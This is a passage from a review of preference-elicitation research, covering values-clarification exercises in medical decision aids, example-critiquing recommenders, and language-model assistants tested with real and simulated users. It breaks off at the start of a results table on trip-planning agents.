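Multicriteria decision analysis led to a better match between people's values and their choices than the other methods did. In several experiments in the review, adults imagined choosing between two operations for colon cancer. Decision analysis and dividing a fixed number of points between the attributes both improved the match, but rating scales and lists of pros and cons did not.

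Decision analysis seems likely to do better because it shows people what their answers imply, but the evidence for this is mixed. Across all the trials, methods that showed the implications did not do statistically significantly better than methods that didn't, and neither did methods that made people face trade-offs. In the few studies that compared exercises directly, feedback on which option fitted best led to somewhat better results, and participants preferred to have it. There is therefore some reason to choose feedback over a plain list of ratings, but not to expect a large improvement.

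Witteman and colleagues also caution that their main findings depend heavily on hypothetical decisions by fairly similar groups of people. Someone imagining colon cancer can follow a program's recommendation without facing the consequences that a real patient would live with after the operation.

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise that adapts each question to the patient's earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between patients' values and choices, but patients felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. How clear people feel is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they choose, just as confidence was in the experiments with imaginary products.

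### Measuring whether a choice fits a person's values

Researchers can judge whether a person's choice matches their values only if they have some record of those values. They usually ask about them in the same study, and the answers may depend on how they ask.

Witteman and colleagues suggest that decision analysis may do well for a circular reason. Suppose a man hurriedly gives 60 of 100 points to preventing the cancer from spreading. The program tells him that surgery fits his answers, he chooses surgery, and the researchers record a match. If he had typed 40, and the program had told him that monitoring fit, they would have recorded a match for choosing monitoring. A match therefore shows only that he followed his stated weights, which may not be right.

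Different exercises can also produce different values. In trials with men considering prostate screening, those who rated and ranked the attributes put more importance on the risk of dying than a control group did. Men who made a series of choices between described options were slightly less likely than controls to call dying the most important attribute. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to have the test. The same intention could therefore count as consistent with a man's values after one exercise and contrary to them after the other. An earlier review also titled *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) found no single best practice for designing these exercises.

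Another problem is that some measures combine values with knowledge. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found only 13 studies that reported how well choices matched values, and six of these used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice. On this measure, a choice is informed if the person knows enough about the option and acts in line with their attitude towards it.

Suppose that 70% of patients act in line with their attitude, with or without a decision aid, and that the aid raises the share who know enough from 40% to 65%. If the two are unrelated, the share who do both, and so make an informed choice, rises from 28% to 45.5%. The aid appears to have helped patients follow their values, but it only taught them facts.

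These invented shares give the same result as the real totals behind the 2024 Cochrane figure. According to *Evidence Profile Q1* from RNAO, a Canadian nurses' association, 45% of people with an aid made a choice that matched their informed values, compared with 28% of those without one. Not every trial used a combined measure, so better knowledge may explain only part of this difference. The results also varied greatly between trials, and *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* (2014) notes that researchers have no standard way to measure the match.

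#### Why the measures may still be useful

In King and colleagues' study, men disliked severe leakage and severe bowel problems much more than severe sexual problems. The order was similar across the treatments they had received and among men who had never had prostate cancer. This suggests a fairly stable view of which side effects are worse, although the groups may still have had different trade-off rates. An aid can rely on such broad priorities even if a man's exact weights change from day to day.

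Researchers could also reduce the circularity by measuring patients' values separately from the exercise. They might ask patients a month later to compare described outcomes, without naming any treatments, and check whether the earlier choice fits those answers. If decision analysis still did better than ratings, its advantage would not be just the result of patients following the program.

Researchers could also follow people to see whether they got what they wanted. If a man cared most about avoiding leakage, researchers could record whether he had any. The Cochrane reviewers planned to include outcomes of this kind, but *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024) reports that no study had measured them. A sensible choice can turn out badly for an individual, but the effect of luck should average out in a large trial.

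Regret is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Decision aids made no difference to regret overall, which could mean that they didn't lead to better choices or that people come to accept whatever they chose. When regret is measured may also matter. In one trial that Witteman and colleagues discuss, an exercise reduced regret, but the reduction appeared only a year after patients had made their decision.

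### When an aid changes what people choose

Lamers and colleagues compared men in Dutch hospitals that offered the website with men in hospitals that did not. Among men suited to monitoring, 70% of the website group chose monitoring, compared with 47% of the comparison group. Among men not suited to it, 53% of the website group had surgery, compared with 35% of the comparison group.

The same website was associated with more use of the least invasive option in one group of men and the most invasive in the other, so a general bias towards mild treatment can't explain both results. Lamers and colleagues suggest that the website may reassure men about choosing an extreme option, or that the men got advice only from urologists, who may favour surgery over radiotherapy. The hospitals may also have differed, because the researchers assigned whole hospitals to use the website or not, and recruited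 only 109 men at those without it.

Lamers and colleagues say the increase in monitoring may mean less overtreatment. That is a reasonable medical judgment if the additional men who chose monitoring wanted to avoid side effects and understood the risk that the cancer would spread. But if the paired statements made monitoring sound wiser than these men would otherwise have thought it was, the decision aid steered them. We can't tell which explanation is right from the treatment figures alone.

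A urologist can also steer patients without a decision aid, and usually leaves no text for reviewers to check. The DCIDA openly nudges patients towards the options that fit their stated values. This limits the designers' influence over the recommendation, though they still choose which attributes patients can weigh.

### Decision aids and AI

A conversational aid could answer a man's questions about leakage, detect that he has misunderstood a percentage, and ask about a concern the designers left out. Researchers have published little evidence on whether such aids lead to better decisions. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of language models in health communication, includes only five studies on shared decision-making.

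*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports "cautious interest". It describes one review of AI in planning care, which found 39 publications that were too varied to combine. That review's search ended in March 2024, so it can't show what current models can do. In another review, patients often found AI-based aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors.

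In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026), doctors of some kidney transplant patients could see an AI estimate of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. Over the following 12 months, 39% of these patients reported talking about what treatment they would have if it failed, compared with 40% of patients whose doctors had no estimate. The trial had only 76 patients, and feedback suggested that doctors made little use of the tool. Putting an estimate in a patient's record may therefore not lead to a conversation, but the trial didn't test an assistant that talks to the patient.

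Everyone in a pamphlet trial reads the same words, but such an assistant may tell one man that monitoring "avoids unnecessary treatment" and another that it "leaves the cancer in place". Researchers testing it would need to keep the transcripts and check whether such differences in wording predicted what the men chose. To find out whether the wording affected their choices, the researchers would have to assign it at random.

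## Interfaces tested with people

Medical decision aids explain the options before people answer much the same question, but designers of shopping sites and AI assistants can replace the question. They can show people a product and ask what is wrong with it, ask what they plan to do with the product, or let them say what they want in their own words. Researchers have tried each approach on real users, often only a few dozen at a time.

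### Judging whether an interface works

A good interface should lead people to the option that suits them best, but researchers have no independent record of which option that is. One substitute is the switching task, in which a participant picks an item using the interface, then reviews every available item and may switch. Researchers treat a first choice that the participant keeps as the item they really preferred. The interface's decision accuracy is the share of participants who keep their first choice.

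Checking whether people keep their first choice after seeing all the options is a tougher test than asking whether they enjoyed the tool. But some participants may keep their choice just to avoid more work, which makes every tool look better than it is. Participants also make the final choice from descriptions rather than experience. A household could read about every heating system in a catalogue, stick with its heat pump, and still regret it in winter. Few researchers in this field follow up with people who have lived with what they chose.

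Many studies measure effort and satisfaction instead, which can be misleading. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) describes a study by Aloysius and colleagues of software that helps people make decisions. Some users rated the importance of each attribute separately, while others compared attributes in pairs, which forced them to face trade-offs. The second group found the work harder and more uncomfortable, thought the software less accurate, and accepted it less readily. These reactions don't show that they made worse choices. A designer who kept the version users rated highest would tend to remove questions that make people face trade-offs, and so learn less about their trade-off rates.

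### Reacting to examples

In example-critiquing, a program shows a few items and the user says what should change. Much of the research dates from the 2000s and comes from a group in Lausanne that included Pearl Pu, Boi Faltings, Li Chen and Paolo Viappiani.

Faltings, Pu and Zhang (2005), in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, explain what can go wrong when a program asks its questions before showing any options. A traveller wants to arrive by 15:00, but the website asks for a departure time. The traveller expects a five-hour journey with a change of planes, and so enters 10:00. The search then misses the best option, a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30. The traveller knew when they wanted to arrive, but had to work out a departure time using a false belief about the flights.

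*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) shows how critiquing avoids this, using the example of a student looking for somewhere to live.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
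| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student begins by asking for a low rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university, but hasn't said so. Option 4 suits her best.

1. The program shows option 1, the cheapest.
2. She notices the furniture and says she wants an unfurnished place. The program adds this to the low rent and shows option 3.
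3. She notices the 14-minute journey and asks for less than ten. The program shows option 4.

The program did not ask her whether she preferred a studio or an apartment. If it had, she might have said "apartment" because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished, and ended up with option 3 or 7.

The program also has to store what she said earlier. Some early tools used only the latest complaint and showed the item closest to the current one that resolved it. With such a tool, the student would go from option 3 to option 7 when she asked for a shorter journey, then back to option 3 when she complained about the rent, and could repeat this loop without ever seeing option 4.

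Critiques can also reveal attributes that nobody had mentioned. In an example from Faltings and colleagues, a person's stated wishes about price, size and location give a suburban flat a score of 0, too low to accept. The person then notices that the flat is two minutes from a bus stop and adds a wish to be near public transport, which raises the score to 100. Perhaps they had wanted this all along and forgotten to say so. But people also look for reasons to support an option they are already leaning towards, and the program would record the same wish in either case.

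#### Showing items the user didn't ask for

People can only criticise the options they see. Viappiani and colleagues describe a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all have 14-inch screens and weigh about three kilos, so the shopper may never learn that lighter laptops are available and never mention weight. The researchers therefore added suggestions to the list: items that don't fit the stated wishes best but could become the favourite if the user also has an unstated wish.

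The program picks suggestions because they differ from what the user has already considered, so they don't necessarily conflict with Bond and colleagues' finding that sample objectives didn't help business students think of more of their own.

In a supervised study, 40 people used the tool both with and without suggestions. Suggestions raised decision accuracy by up to 78% for about the same effort. *Increasing user decision accuracy using suggestions* (Pu, Viappiani and Faltings, 2006) reports a gain of up to 75%. Both figures are best-case relative increases. For example, if 30% of users had found their favourite without suggestions, a 78% increase would bring the figure to about 53%, and nearly half would still have missed it.

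*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) compares two versions of example-critiquing with an ordinary web form, where people fill in their preferences and get the closest matches. Decision accuracy was almost three times as high with critiquing, which took only slightly more effort. *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (Chen and Pu, 2010) cites studies in which people who used critiquing were more accurate, and more certain of their preferences, than people who used a ranked list. Certainty alone is weak evidence, but the accuracy results all favor critiquing, though they come largely from the people who built the tools.

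These results come from older programs that offered fixed menus of attributes and weights. A present-day assistant can accept a complaint such as "too gloomy" and work out what it means for the search, so the old accuracy figures may not apply to it. The reason for showing a varied set of items still holds, because a shopper who sees only three-kilo laptops is no more likely to mention weight in a chat window than on a form.

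### Asking what the product is for

Randall, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2007) studied two approaches to product design, which they called parameter-based and needs-based. A heating website using the first would ask a household for an output in kilowatts and a water temperature. A website using the second would ask how much the household cares about warm bedrooms, quiet and low bills, then work out the specification itself.

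People can answer needs-based questions without technical knowledge, but their answers, like the importance ratings in the medical studies, don't provide a trade-off rate. The household may also be unable to tell if the program turns a need into the wrong specification.

Questions about use are narrower. Kostric and colleagues (2021) based such questions on Amazon customer reviews. A reviewer who writes that fat tyres are "perfect for conquering tough terrain" has linked an attribute to an activity. The researchers picked out 1,115 such sentences about 12 types of product, including bikes and birdhouses, and paid people to turn them into questions a salesperson might ask, such as whether the customer would like a bike that is great for tough terrain. About a quarter of the sentences were too vague to use. The researchers then trained a language model to turn the sentences into questions,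 and its largest version correctly classified whether a sentence could become a question 88% of the time.

Some of the model's questions were useless. One was whether the customer needed a grill "that is good for grilling certain things", which everybody would say yes to. Another combined air travel, a camping trip and packing for a few days, so a "yes" could have referred to any of them.

The experiment tested whether the questions were usable. No shopper used them to choose a bicycle, so the paper doesn't show whether answering them would help a beginner choose a better one.

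### Novices and experts

Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju (2025), in *Should We Tailor the Talk?*, tested something closer to a real choice. They asked 30 master's and PhD students in computer science to find research papers with the help of a chatbot. Half the design concerned familiarity, with some students searching for papers in their own field and others for papers in physics. Each student collected five papers on a topic in each of three conditions:

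- **Direct:** The chatbot sent short messages quickly, suggested related topics and offered buttons.
- **Explanatory:** It wrote longer, more polite messages, explained the terms the student had used and checked that it had understood before recommending anything.
- **Free to switch:** Students could change between the two styles.

A language model scored each paper's relevance from 0 to 2, and a computer scientist checked the scores.

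| Topic | Direct | Explanatory | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Physics | 0.66 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

When choosing physics papers, a topic they knew little about, students did much better with the chatbot's explanatory style. In computer science, their own field, they did slightly better with the direct style. Satisfaction followed the same pattern. For physics, it averaged 4.63 out of 7 with the explanatory style and 4.21 with the direct one. For computer science, it averaged 4.01 with the explanatory style and 4.43 with the direct one.

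The two styles differed in speed, politeness and use of buttons as well as in explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the difference in results, though they are the most likely cause. The case for letting people switch styles is weaker than it looks, because that condition always came last, after students had practised twice, and its overall average of 1.19 barely exceeds the 1.16 for the explanatory style. An outsider can also judge relevance to a set topic, but not how much a household should pay for a quieter heat pump. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations help with missing knowledge, but it provides little evidence about missing trade-off rates.

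An earlier study by Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2009) reached a similar result. According to *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026), it found that people who know a subject respond better to structured questions about attributes, while people who know little about it benefit more from guidance and examples. This fits the laboratory finding that familiarity changes how much the form of a question matters.

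#### Can an assistant tell who is a novice?

An assistant has to know who it is dealing with to choose the right style. *RecQuest* is a game designed to collect conversations that reveal people's knowledge. A player reads a short story, for example about photographing distant birds in flight for a conservation group, and talks to a chatbot to find the one camera out of 50 that fits it. Players earned a £1 bonus for picking the right item. The researchers collected 515 conversations about bicycles, laptops, cameras, running shoes and smartwatches.

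Before playing, people rated their own knowledge and took a test of 30 true-or-false statements. Their ratings matched their scores poorly. The top fifth on the test found the right item 40.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the bottom fifth. But self-described experts succeeded less often than self-described novices (36.4% vs. 44.4%).

Kostric and colleagues conclude that self-ratings are misleading and that the test is the better measure. The poor agreement between the two is itself a good reason not to rely on questions like "How much do you know about cameras?" But the success rates add little evidence, because each fifth contains only about 100 people and a gap of 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The chatbot also gave everyone unusual help, since it knew the hidden item and framed its answers accordingly.

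Novices and experts both talked about specifications and uses, with no sharp division between the groups. Experts mentioned more specific attributes per conversation (9.0, compared with 6.8 for novices), but they also said more about how they would use the product. Attributes made up 62.6% of what experts said about their needs and 59.8% of what novices said. Novices may have picked up some of their vocabulary from the chatbot, which asked about attributes by name.

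Language models did badly at sorting people into novices, intermediates and experts from the transcripts. The most accurate one, which the researchers had trained on 310 of the conversations, was right 52.4% of the time and put most people in the middle group. If that group held about 60% of people, as the cut-offs imply, always answering "intermediate" would have been more accurate. The other models were small or are now dated, and current ones might well do better. For now, an assistant could avoid having to classify people by offering an optional explanation with each question.

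### Effort, liking and how much people say

Pommeranz and colleagues compared eight ways of stating preferences about holidays. The 27 possible holidays combined three places, three kinds of accommodation and three types of trip. The 32 participants, mainly students and researchers in information technology, put cards in order, rated attributes or whole holidays, and moved from one holiday to another by changing one attribute at a time. They also used a button with a cartoon face whose expression changed from happy to angry or afraid as they moved the mouse.

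Ordering all 27 holidays was the hardest task and the least popular. People generally liked the easy tasks, except for the face button. The table gives average scores for three of the tasks. People rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they liked each task and how much effort it took. They also judged how well a list of holidays based on their answers matched what they wanted.

| Task | Effort | Liking | Fit of the list |
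|---|---|---|---|
| Rate attributes on a scale | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Rate whole holidays on a scale | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Rate whole holidays with the face button | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The face button took more effort than the ordinary scale and produced worse lists, but people liked it at least as much. Pommeranz and colleagues attribute the worse lists to the way their program turned facial expressions into a ranking, rather than to the button itself. A company that had measured only how much people liked the button would have had no reason to notice that the lists were worse.

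In an additive value model, a person's favourite holiday combines their favourite place, accommodation and type of trip, and their least favourite combines the worst of each, so the two should have nothing in common. But when participants searched by moving between holidays, about a third ended up with a favourite and a least favourite that shared at least one feature, a pattern that did not show up with the other methods. For example, someone might love camping in Scandinavia and hate the idea of camping on a city trip. Some of these people may not have cared about the shared feature, or may have stopped searching too soon, but anyone whose tastes do combine in this way will get poor advice from a program that asks about each attribute separately.

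In a second study, 41 people rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of celebrities. They had to give each a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a neutral rating, and could then add stars, a facial expression and finally their own words. In most cases they gave only the required rating. They gave more detail about items they owned, were familiar with or had an opinion about, though familiarity no longer made a clear difference once the researchers took ownership into account.

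Participants would not have gotten better recommendations by saying more, so real shoppers might say more than they did. But an assistant that waits for people to volunteer details will probably get the least detail from those who are new to the subject, and it could misread their short answers as a lack of strong preferences.

### Language models that ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can get people to express their preferences. They recruited 388 participants for tasks in three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

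Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method. Some wrote down their views without help. In the article task, others labelled real articles by whether they would read them. GPT-4 questioned the rest, using test cases, yes-or-no questions, or open questions such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. One test case about the bread might be whether a starving person may steal a loaf that would otherwise go to waste.

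Participants then judged a fixed set of 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 addresses. GPT-4 estimated the probability of each answer from what the person had said earlier. The main score was higher for methods that led to good predictions quickly.

Open questions worked better than both written descriptions and labelled examples for articles. They also worked better than written descriptions for email addresses, and about as well for the moral question. People found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

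Part of the advantage was speed. For predictions made after the full five minutes, the model's questions still generally did better, but the differences were not always statistically significant. The model also did not always follow its instructions to cover many topics. In one conversation, a mention of post-apocalyptic fiction led to more than ten further exchanges, and the model was still asking about the subject at the end.

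A model that asks the questions might also change people's minds. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how many people said yes to each test item after talking to the model and after writing alone. The proportions were similar, so the questions did not push the group in one direction, though they could still have moved individuals in opposite directions.

The email task shows why predicting a person is different from helping them. Most people know only part of the official standard for email addresses, and the model scored well if it reproduced a participant's mistaken beliefs about which characters an address may contain. A teacher would want to know those beliefs before a lesson, but a programmer who built a sign-up form from the participant's answers would turn away customers with valid addresses.

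The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and much more capable models have since replaced it. These may ask better questions, but predicting more accurately what someone will say would not remove this difficulty.

### Drawing out a programmer's decisions

AI agents that write software make many choices that the programmer never mentioned. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, an assistant that asks about these choices first. The programmer types a goal, such as controlling who can see what on a website for reviewing conference papers, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions like "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?"

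Each question comes with an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code, so the programmer compares described options. The programmer can also add a comment, for example that authors' names should be hidden from reviewers too. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list, writes tests for each decision, and then changes the code.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that used the same model. With Aporia, they made about three times as many decisions but didn't report significantly more effort. Nine said its questions raised points they hadn't thought of.

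Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their software followed. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did. On average, people got 4.7% of the rules they described wrong with Aporia, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Since each person described 10 or 11 rules, that is about one mistake for every two programmers with Aporia and more than one per programmer with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the papers.

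The gain in understanding probably has more than one cause. The questions made people think, but people could also go back to the list of decisions, and several did. The final survey asked about the same kind of rules as Aporia's questions, which gave its users some of the advantage that readers of a decision aid have on a knowledge test. People can also know what the code does without having chosen well. A programmer may understand that reviewers can see each other's names and realize only after a complaint that this was a bad idea. The sessions were too short to show whether people would regret their choices, and Kasibatla and colleagues suggest a longer study.

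The researchers adopted yes-or-no questions after people testing early versions found it tiring to write out every answer. But these questions also make it very easy to agree, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another saw from the linked code that the website already limited each paper to three reviewers, and accepted the limit because it was there, though they would normally have said no. Aporia listed this as the participant's own decision. The participant may have been making sensible use of new information about the project, or may have been deferring to a number that some earlier programmer had picked without much thought.

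## AI agents tested with simulated users

Kasibatla and colleagues needed 50 minutes from each of 14 programmers to compare two coding assistants. Researchers who want to compare a dozen assistants over thousands of conversations usually replace the people with simulated users. A simulated user is a program that plays a user with hidden preferences so that researchers can score an assistant. It usually consists of a list of preferences, rules about when it can reveal them, and a language model that puts the replies into words.

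Researchers have a full list of what each simulated user wants, which they don't have for real shoppers. They must also decide how the user comes to know what is on that list, and this decision can determine much of the result before the test begins. Many earlier simulators assumed that users know all their preferences and state them when asked, so a clarifying question always worked. Several studies from 2026 drop that assumption.

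### A shopper who can't answer every question

In CoShop, a test by Saracay and colleagues, an AI agent helps a simulated shopper find a garment, a film or a book. The test has 100 shoppers for each kind of product, and every shopper is modelled on a real customer. The shopper's hidden target is the last item that customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five, and the features of that item are the shopper's preferences. A clothes shopper has about 37 preferences and is aware of about four at the start.

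The agent can elicit the others, but the method has to suit the feature. The names for the three kinds of feature come from economics.

| Kind of feature | What makes the shopper aware of the preference | Average number per clothes shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question is enough | 6.1 |
| Experience | Seeing an example | 21.5 |
| Credence | An explanation | 9.1 |

The conversation lasts up to five turns, in which the agent can ask 20 questions and show ten items. The agent then searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences revealed so far, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

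Saracay and colleagues sort the features by purchase history. If a customer bought striped clothes far more often than expected from the catalogue, the simulated shopper can answer a question about stripes. If the customer bought them about as often as expected, the shopper needs an example. If stripes are rare in the catalogue or the customer seldom bought them, the shopper needs an explanation. This is a crude measure of knowledge, because someone who buys stripes at an average rate probably knows what they are and doesn't mind either way.

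#### The sweater study

A study of 25 people provides evidence that real people need different kinds of help. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

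These are high rates, and an interface that offered only a list of necklines would have recorded guesses instead. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and someone who asked to see necklines and looked at several may feel obliged to name one. The researchers also didn't check whether people gave the same answer a week later, and they had no comparison group that was asked the question a second time without help.

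#### What the agents did

The table gives the percentage of shoppers who ended up with their target.

| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time on average when it received the full list of preferences at the start, compared with about 28% when it had to elicit them. This suggests that searching the catalogue was not the main obstacle.

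Part of that fall occurs because the agent can ask only 20 questions and a film shopper has about 88 preferences, so even a perfectly informed shopper would leave many unstated. A better comparison is with a version of the test in which the shopper could answer a direct question about any feature. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time in that version and about 28% in the standard one, so the shopper's inability to answer roughly halved its success rate.

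The agents handled the conversation badly. GPT-5.2 ended it after two turns in 37% of cases, and a fifth of its questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, typically used all five turns and had the best average. No agent explained technical features without being asked, although their instructions summarised the theory of which features need explaining.

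The agents also described their examples poorly, often repeating only the features the shopper had asked for. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. This is a good reason to describe options fully, but the simulated shopper could take in a list of dozens of features at once, and a person would probably skim it.

The test may be somewhat biased against questions. A language model identifies which features each of the agent's messages refers to, and it was right for only 74% of questions, compared with 94% of example items. Some sensible questions may therefore have had no effect.

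*ACCORD* (2026) tests a similar difficulty in shopping and travel. A simulated shopper might not know that running shoes can have carbon-fibre plates, and want them only after the agent mentions a pair with plates. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Preferences that users discovered during the conversation were among the hardest to satisfy, along with those that no available option could meet. Telling the models to consider what they didn't know before each step made no real difference.

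### Training an assistant to offer possibilities

A shopping agent can only show what is in the catalogue, but an assistant that writes or draws can make an example on the spot. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do this, using a simulated user whose preferences form a tree.

One branch of a tree might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". A user who has only reached "pet" cannot answer the question "What type of pet?" But if the assistant suggests a cat, or writes a poem about one, the user recognises the idea, can ask for it from then on, and can move on to the branches below "cat".

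Near misses also move the simulated user towards its preference. If the preference is a cat and the assistant offers a dog or a rabbit, each offer adds 0.25 to a running total. When the total passes a hidden threshold, set at random between 0 and 1, the user moves halfway towards the preference and can hint at it, for instance by asking for a smaller animal. After the total passes the threshold again, the user can say "cat". With a threshold of 0.6, it takes three near misses to reach the first stage.

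The researchers built each tree backwards from an existing story, news article or drawing. A language model listed the specific requirements the work met, then made them gradually vaguer. Each work's trees contained about 27 preferences on average.

#### The reward

After each reply, the simulator calculates a reward:

reward = number of preferences newly discovered − length penalty

In most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond the first 250, up to a maximum of 1. A 650-token reply that brings out two preferences earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a 2,000-token reply that brings out the same two earns 1.

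To produce training data, the researchers had two existing models reply to the same message and marked the reply with the higher reward as "chosen". These pairs resemble the comparisons companies collect from annotators, except that the simulator's rules determined the winner. The two small models learned first from the chosen replies and then from the pairs. One of them, Qwen3-8B, also had a final round of training in which it received the reward directly.

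The table shows how much of the trees the assistants uncovered in five turns, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score leaves out preferences that every assistant found and those that none did. "Before" is the best score among versions without the new training, including those given special instructions.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
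| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The gains were moderate, and Llama had none in technical writing. Simply telling Llama to help users discover what they want lowered its scores, because it mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Qwen, given the same instruction, offered concrete options and usually improved.

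Kim and colleagues checked that the trained Llama hadn't just learned the quirks of one simulator. It still beat the best alternative by between 6% and 9% when they changed the language model simulating the user or some of the rules. It also did better in a separate test where the simulated user knew exactly what they wanted from the start, so it had evidently not lost the ability to help people who can already say what they want.

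#### Seventy-five people writing

The researchers then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original plus instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, and a lead of one person over the original model isn't enough to confirm the gains from the simulation. People also rated their finished writing higher with the trained version and tended to finish sooner. Those results are more encouraging, but the study is too small to draw many conclusions from.

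Some participants said that the trained assistant "knew my needs" or anticipated their thoughts. The assistant may have discovered preferences they already had, or it may have helped construct new ones by making an attractive suggestion that they adopted. Both would feel the same to participants, so they have no way to tell which happened. Others found the options overwhelming, or complained that the assistant had deleted an idea they only wanted it to adjust.

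Kim and colleagues state that they model discovery. In their model, an assistant can bring out a preference only if it is already in the tree, and users never give up a preference once they have found it. To check the second assumption, they looked for people who contradicted an earlier request, such as by asking for fantasy and then for something grounded in reality, and found this in 4 of the 75 conversations. They may have missed some cases because they read only those that a language model had flagged. More importantly, people who stick to a request for 15 minutes may not have had the preference before they started. People in the anchoring experiments also stuck to an arbitrary first price.

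### Asking about a trip or showing one

CoShop and DiscoverLLM are mostly about eliciting single preferences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study trade-offs directly in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* Their agents help a simulated user revise a request before a separate program plans a trip.

One request is for a three-day trip to Savannah for two people on a $1,400 budget. The traveller asks for restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average and for lodging rated at least 3.0. Only 3 of the 23 available restaurants meet the cuisine condition, and two of those cost more than $100 a meal for the pair. The traveller cares a great deal about the cost of meals and very little about the number of cuisines, but the request doesn't mention meal costs.

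About 7.4 million trips are possible, and the traveller would accept 51,915 of them. The request as written allows 20 trips, of which 7 are acceptable. If the agent adds a trade-off, allowing up to six cuisines if meals cost no more than $56 on average, the request allows 2,680 trips, of which 81% are acceptable.

#### How the simulated traveller decides

The traveller has fixed weights on six attributes. The program scores each trip by adding up its weighted attribute scores, as in the additive value model, and subtracting a penalty if the trip is over budget. The traveller accepts a trip if it scores no more than 0.05 below the best trip the original request allowed, on a scale from −1 to 1. One condition, in this case the lodging rating, is a deal-breaker, so a trip that fails it is rejected however well it scores on everything else.

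The agent never sees the weights. It has ten units of feedback and uses one for each question it asks or trip it shows the traveller. The traveller replies in a sentence or two without giving numbers.

#### How the score works

Zhang and colleagues score the revised request on two measures. Precision is the share of the trips it allows that the traveller would accept. Recall is the share of all acceptable trips that it allows. Both measures give more weight to trips the traveller would clearly love or hate than to borderline ones. The score, called F1, combines them:

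F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One agent achieved a precision of 32.9 and a recall of 45.6 for Savannah, which gives an F1 of 38.2. A request that allows everything has perfect recall but almost no precision, so its F1 is close to zero. A very strict request can have high precision but very low recall, which also makes its F1 low.

A request's F1 is a reasonable guide to whether the planner will reach an acceptable outcome. When two requests for the same trip led the planner to one acceptable and one unacceptable outcome, the acceptable one came from the request with the higher F1 in 87% of cases.

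#### Equal budgets, different results

To compare ways of using the ten units, the researchers restricted Gemini 3.6 Flash to one method at a time and ran each method on 88 trips. In the table, "accepted" is the percentage of trips for which the planner then produced a plan the traveller would take. The figures are averages over trips, so the average F1 can't be calculated from the average precision and recall.

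| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
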